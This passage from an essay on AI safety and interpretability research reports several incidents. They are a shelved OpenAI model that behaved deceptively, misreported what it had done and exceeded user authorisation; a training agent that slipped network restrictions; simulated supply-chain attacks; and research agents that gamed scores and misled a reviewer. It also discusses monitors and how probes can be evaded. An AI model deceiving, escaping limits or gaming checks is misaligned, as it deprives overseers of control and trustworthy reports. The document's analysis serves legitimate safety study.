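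A better safety result for one model does not guarantee a better one for the next. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe.

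The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This trade-off resembles the one on CIFAR-10, where networks that resist small changes to images make more mistakes on unaltered images. But researchers have measured the CIFAR-10 trade-off over many networks, whereas Jain's account concerns one model and doesn't indicate whether better training could remove the conflict. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the decline.

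The decision is good evidence that testing can stop a release. The reported faults were in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI could find them by comparing the model's actions with its permissions and with its own account of those actions. That comparison is harder without a full record of the model's actions, or when the model behaves differently under test.

Outside tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra also suggest that safety has not improved steadily. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. This is consistent with the fall in flags on coding work, because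 a model can improve on common tasks and get worse on a rare kind. An average over everyday work is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in other settings.

Training can also go wrong before anyone tests the finished model. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training without internet access, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Such monitoring is useful, but here it did not keep the breach from lasting for hours.

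### How far the record applies to interpretability

Robustness researchers have to defend against an opponent who searches for any input on which the defence fails. Explaining how a network adds two numbers involves no opponent, so an explanation that holds for 95 per cent of inputs can be valuable even if a search would find exceptions. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 robustness is therefore weak evidence that circuits or features will be equally hard to find.

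Interpretability methods also face adversaries once people use them to control a model. Training against a probe can teach the model to evade it, and users who want to misuse the model will look for requests that the probe misses. Rando and colleagues warn that methods for detecting altered images from a network's activations also looked promising until newer attacks defeated them. A tool used only to study a finished model faces less of this pressure than one built into training or public monitoring.

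A guarantee has to cover the worst case even when there is no opponent. Salvatore and colleagues' results matter here because a feature that responds only to cats in every photograph a researcher has collected may also respond to countless images that nobody has looked at. Most of those images don't matter to an engineer who only wants to understand typical behaviour. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "cautionary tale" for aligning AI systems with human intentions, since the space of possible inputs there is at least as large as it is for images.

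The history of overstated defences applies more directly to interpretability, where researchers often design a method and then choose the examples that test it, as the early robustness researchers did. Image researchers corrected many of their errors by agreeing on one task, one limit on how much an image could be changed, and one set of searches for changes that fool the network, and by having outsiders run those searches. Interpretability has no equally accepted test, so its researchers may find it harder to notice when their gains begin to shrink.

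## Research effort, automation and predictions of success

The CIFAR-10 record shows how much robustness improved each year, but not how much work each improvement took. That matters for forecasting because a field can keep advancing after it has solved its easy problems if enough new researchers join it.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

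growth = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the effective number of researchers, and research productivity is the growth that each of them produces. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity was falling in every area it examines.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. From the early 1970s the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35 per cent a year. By the time of the study, maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers. The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) puts the fall in research productivity at 6.8 per cent a year. Productivity therefore halved about every ten years, and the industry kept its pace by doubling its research effort over the same interval. At the later productivity, the original number of researchers would have achieved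 growth of only 35 / 18 = 1.9 per cent a year, and a doubling would have taken about 36 years. This calculation slightly exaggerates the effect of hiring, because a smaller workforce would have used up fewer of the easy ideas.

The same arithmetic works for an imaginary field in which productivity halves every five years:

| Year | Researchers | Growth per 100 researchers, per cent | Total growth, per cent |
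|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 400 | 5 | 20 |
| 15 | 800 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 20 | 800 | 1.25 | 10 |

Someone looking only at the results would see no slowdown for 15 years. Then hiring stops, and growth halves within five years. Growing effort can therefore make up for growing difficulty, but only while effort grows at least as fast as productivity falls. A field of a few hundred people can sustain that much more easily than one that already employs most of the people who could do the work.

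The calculation also needs a measure that can keep growing. Chip density could double many times, but the share of a network that people can explain can't pass 100 per cent. For a safety tool, the share of faults it misses is a better measure. Halving that share from 40 per cent to 20, and then to 10, would be steady progress, even though the second drop is half the size of the first. Robustness research slowed on this measure too. The share of CIFAR-10 images on which the best network failed fell by 39 per cent between 2018 and 2020, and by 28 per cent over the next four years.

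### Counting people and papers

Interpretability research has clearly grown, but the available counts measure different things. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had only recently reached a couple of hundred people. Wiblin puts it at a handful five years earlier. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended a workshop on the subject at the NeurIPS conference later that year, though many of them presumably work mostly on other things. Technical AI safety as a whole had roughly 600 full-time staff at known organisations in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, but this excludes many academics.

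Counts of papers vary even more. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a search of the database Scopus for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Yet a single workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). The next two editions received 320 and 801.

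Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, doubt that all of this growth is research effort in the usual sense. The share of submissions with only one author rose from 9 to 24 per cent in two years, and one person was first author of six papers in the same edition. A program that detects AI-written text flagged little in the best papers and the most in rejected papers. Reviewing suffered as well. Some AI-written papers had one review that read as human and one that read as AI-written, and the score in the AI-written review was 1.38 points higher on average, though there were only 24 such papers. The detector measures style, so it can't distinguish a sloppy paper from a careful one whose author wanted help with English. Still, a submission is no longer reliable evidence that somebody spent weeks on a problem.

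The field's research productivity can't be measured, even with a perfect count of researchers, because nobody has agreed what its output is. In the eight months between Anthropic's two main studies of sparse autoencoders, the largest dictionary grew 256-fold, from 131,072 features to 33.6 million. Staff numbers could not plausibly have grown nearly as fast, so productivity measured in features rose sharply. But productivity measured in circuits was close to zero. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, judged in about January 2025 that the indirect-object circuit of 2022 was still roughly the most interesting one anyone had found in a language model. Counting Anthropic's attribution graphs, which came out two months later, would change that verdict, but each graph covers a single prompt rather than a behaviour, so the unit of output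 would change too.

Researchers also disagree about whether more people should work on interpretability, since this may leave fewer for other safety research. Amodei wants other companies to invest more in it, and encourages academics to join because much of the work needs little computing power. Nanda and Segerie think interpretability is already too popular compared with other safety research. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who strongly disagreed with most of Segerie's essay, granted that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

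### Ten failures with a score

AI systems could raise research effort without any hiring. The most favourable evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, and the automated researchers were agents based on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model acts against what people want from it, including deception, flattery, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents had to reduce each failure by training a small open model further, and they did not try to explain the model.

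For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, and picks a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has seen any result.
3. Another AI system checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
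4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and posts the result for all five agents to read.

The score for one benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

score = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1, so it scores 0.5. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. Scores of 0.5 and 0.02 have an ordinary average of 0.26 but a geometric mean of √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1. They also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

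The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a benchmark they had not been told about, and the methods chosen for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Variety in the benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimised for only one did not find methods that generalised.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. Each had published on one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, excluding the training chips, compared with the $150 the researchers paid each person.

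Chen and colleagues rightly don't regard this as a fair comparison. The people could not test an idea and revise it, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 2 points, the top-scoring one would look about 5 points better than it was. The researchers add that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and that people at leading companies might have had stronger ideas.

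One result bears more directly on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5, working as the automated researcher, tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, whereas Anthropic's full training presumably had to meet many other goals too.

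The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor that read their work, including their chains of thought, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 methods were included in the reported results. The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor could have missed some cases.

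### Two questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions. The agent working on each question had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

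Both questions were close to interpretability. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect, perhaps from signals inside the model, that a model for tabular data has been given data unlike what it was built for. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines with almost no help, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. The other tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge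 leap". An AI reviewer had made the same objection before the agent submitted the paper, and the agent had responded to such criticism by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems are better at judging research than at producing it. That would be good news, because developers could train agents against a reliable judge. But the researchers can't tell how accurate the judge is. The AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw, so the fact that it was right about these two doesn't show that it can tell good drafts from bad ones.

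Two papers are a tiny sample, and the human reviewers, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. The result is hard to dismiss, though, because the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well on the ten failures. The most obvious difference between the set-ups, though not the only one, is that Chen and colleagues' agents learned within an hour or so whether an idea had worked.

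### Which parts of the work automation speeds up

Some interpretability work can be checked quickly in this way. A program can score how well a label predicts a neuron's activations, measure the length of a proof about a small network, or check whether an auditor found a planted fault. Automation should greatly reduce the effort such work takes, and to some extent it already has, since language models now write most feature labels.

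The danger is that agents will raise a score that does not measure understanding. Automatic labelling scores are nearly the same for a trained network as for a random one, and a circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 100 per cent if researchers change how they switch off the rest of the model. An agent given 48 hours and a leaderboard would probably find many more ways to raise scores without improving the explanations. People would then have thousands of high-scoring explanations and no good way to tell which were true.

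Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a general version of this problem. Their argument goes:

1. Alignment research includes tasks with no clear test of success.
2. People find it hard to supervise many of those tasks.
3. Automated research on them will therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.
4. Developers could then be confident that they had aligned a new system when they had not.

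The argument doesn't require the agents to have bad intentions. The outcome it describes is worse than failing to find a solution, because people who know they have failed can stop. The third step of the argument is the weakest, since errors that people miss in one study may come to light when somebody relies on its result. Researchers discovered the flaws in Guided Backpropagation this way, but it took them years, and a company that retrains its models every few months may be using newer models by then.

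Slow experiments also limit how many ideas agents can test. With training runs of 30 minutes, Chen and colleagues' agents could try well over a hundred ideas per failure. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, 16 consecutive tries take 48 days. The researchers expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. For failures that have no benchmark, they have only proposals, such as training a model to forecast them.

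The same automation could make models harder to understand. An agent can pick a training method by its score without any explanation of why it works, so a model can become safer while its developers understand less about it. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the methods grew more complex over time for every failure studied, and the added complexity did not clearly account for the better scores. The written record of how a model was made may also become less complete. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and said this had saved researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page system card does not mention it. If agents speed up the design of new models, interpretability researchers will also have less time to study each one before it is out of date.

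Chen and colleagues took some precautions. The short papers let a person see what each method does, and in the work on larger models the researchers rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. Developers under commercial pressure may take neither precaution.

### Scoring the predictions

Before the two agents started, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators to predict the results. The median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But 9 of the 11 who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents fixed nearly all their errors. The collaborators were informed and were predicting events only a few weeks away. Forecasts about interpretability concern events years away, and most don't include a number, so their accuracy can only be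 scored roughly.

| Who and when | Claim | Standard assumed | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, 2023 | Superposition is now mainly an engineering problem | A nearly complete account of a model's features | Half right |
| Segerie, 2023 | Most goals are easier to reach without interpretability | Useful | Largely right, with exceptions since |
| Amodei, 2025 | Tools will reliably detect most problems by 2027 | Reliable | Behind, on public evidence |
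| Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025 | Returns from the mechanistic branch are close to nil | Useful | Now too strong |
| Nanda, 2025 | A high chance of a medium-sized benefit | Useful | Holding up |
| Horvitz and West, 2026 | Understanding is falling behind | Keeping up with AI's progress | Too early to score |

Chris Olah made his remark in the year that Anthropic first extracted readable features from a one-layer model. It implied that if the method worked there, the remaining task was to scale it up. The engineering succeeded, and Olah was right that scale would bring many more features, but he was too quick to treat the scientific question as settled. Larger dictionaries did not eliminate absorption, and separate training runs still produced mostly different features. Nick Cammarata now disputes that superposition was the right problem at all.

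Dario Amodei based his 2027 target on new results with circuits and on the auditing game in which several teams found a planted fault. He has in mind a check-up with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. The field is well short of that, since AI agents with tools that read a model's internals still failed more often than they succeeded in blind tests on planted faults. The deadline has not passed, and Anthropic may have better tools than it has published. Amodei also made a separate bet on having an "MRI for AI" by sometime between 2030 and 2035. He thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so the tool could meet that later date and still come too late.

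Nanda once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer language models. By July 2025 his forecast had changed from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had seen simple probes outperform elaborate methods, and no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before companies deploy very powerful ones. His team has since adopted the pragmatic strategy. "Medium big deal" is too vague to refute easily, but Google's use of probes in Gemini is the kind of benefit he meant. He would like tools that detect deception with moderate reliability, as one safeguard among several.

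How much such a tool adds depends on what the other safeguards miss. Wiblin suggests that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help a good deal. On a simple reading, that tool would still miss 19 per cent of dangerous thoughts. If a chain-of-thought monitor misses 20 per cent and the two fail independently, both would miss only 3.8 per cent. If they tend to fail on the same cases, perhaps because the model is doing something nobody has thought of, both could miss up to 19 per cent.

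Dan Hendrycks's main argument is that one person can grasp little of a network. He sets no date, and no single result could refute the argument. His claim about returns can be checked, and Anthropic's experiments on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence against it. They don't clearly refute it, because some of the directions in those experiments came from comparing pairs of prompts, which is close to the representation engineering he recommends.

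Segerie is the only one of these people who has published a claim-by-claim score of his own predictions, rating how likely he thought each argument in his August 2023 essay was to be right. He stood by his view that interpretability had not reliably predicted what future systems would do, and reported little progress in reverse engineering. He withdrew a warning that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. He had called auditing deception with interpretability "out of reach", and now thought that slightly too strong. He was also unsure about his central claim that most goals are easier to reach without interpretability, although he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary ones on a realistic task. He had become more hopeful, mainly because sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and because of representation engineering. Several of the large comparisons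 that autoencoders lost came out in the next few months, but his reasons for hope in representation engineering have held up better.

Changes of mind like these deserve more weight than steady convictions. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, lowered his expectations, while Segerie, who had made a well-known case against the field, raised his. They ended up fairly close together, expecting a useful tool but no guarantee. Amodei and Hendrycks have both kept to positions that suit their wider programmes. They may still be right, but their confidence is weaker evidence for an outsider.

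Horvitz and West's warning and Amodei's race between interpretability and model intelligence are both about relative speed. Better tools would not refute the warning if models changed even faster. Auditors could check it by running the same kind of blind test every year, using that year's best tools on that year's best models. If the detection rate fell even though newer tools did better on older models, understanding would be falling behind. AuditBench can't be used to measure this yet, because all 56 of its models come from one Llama model released in 2024.
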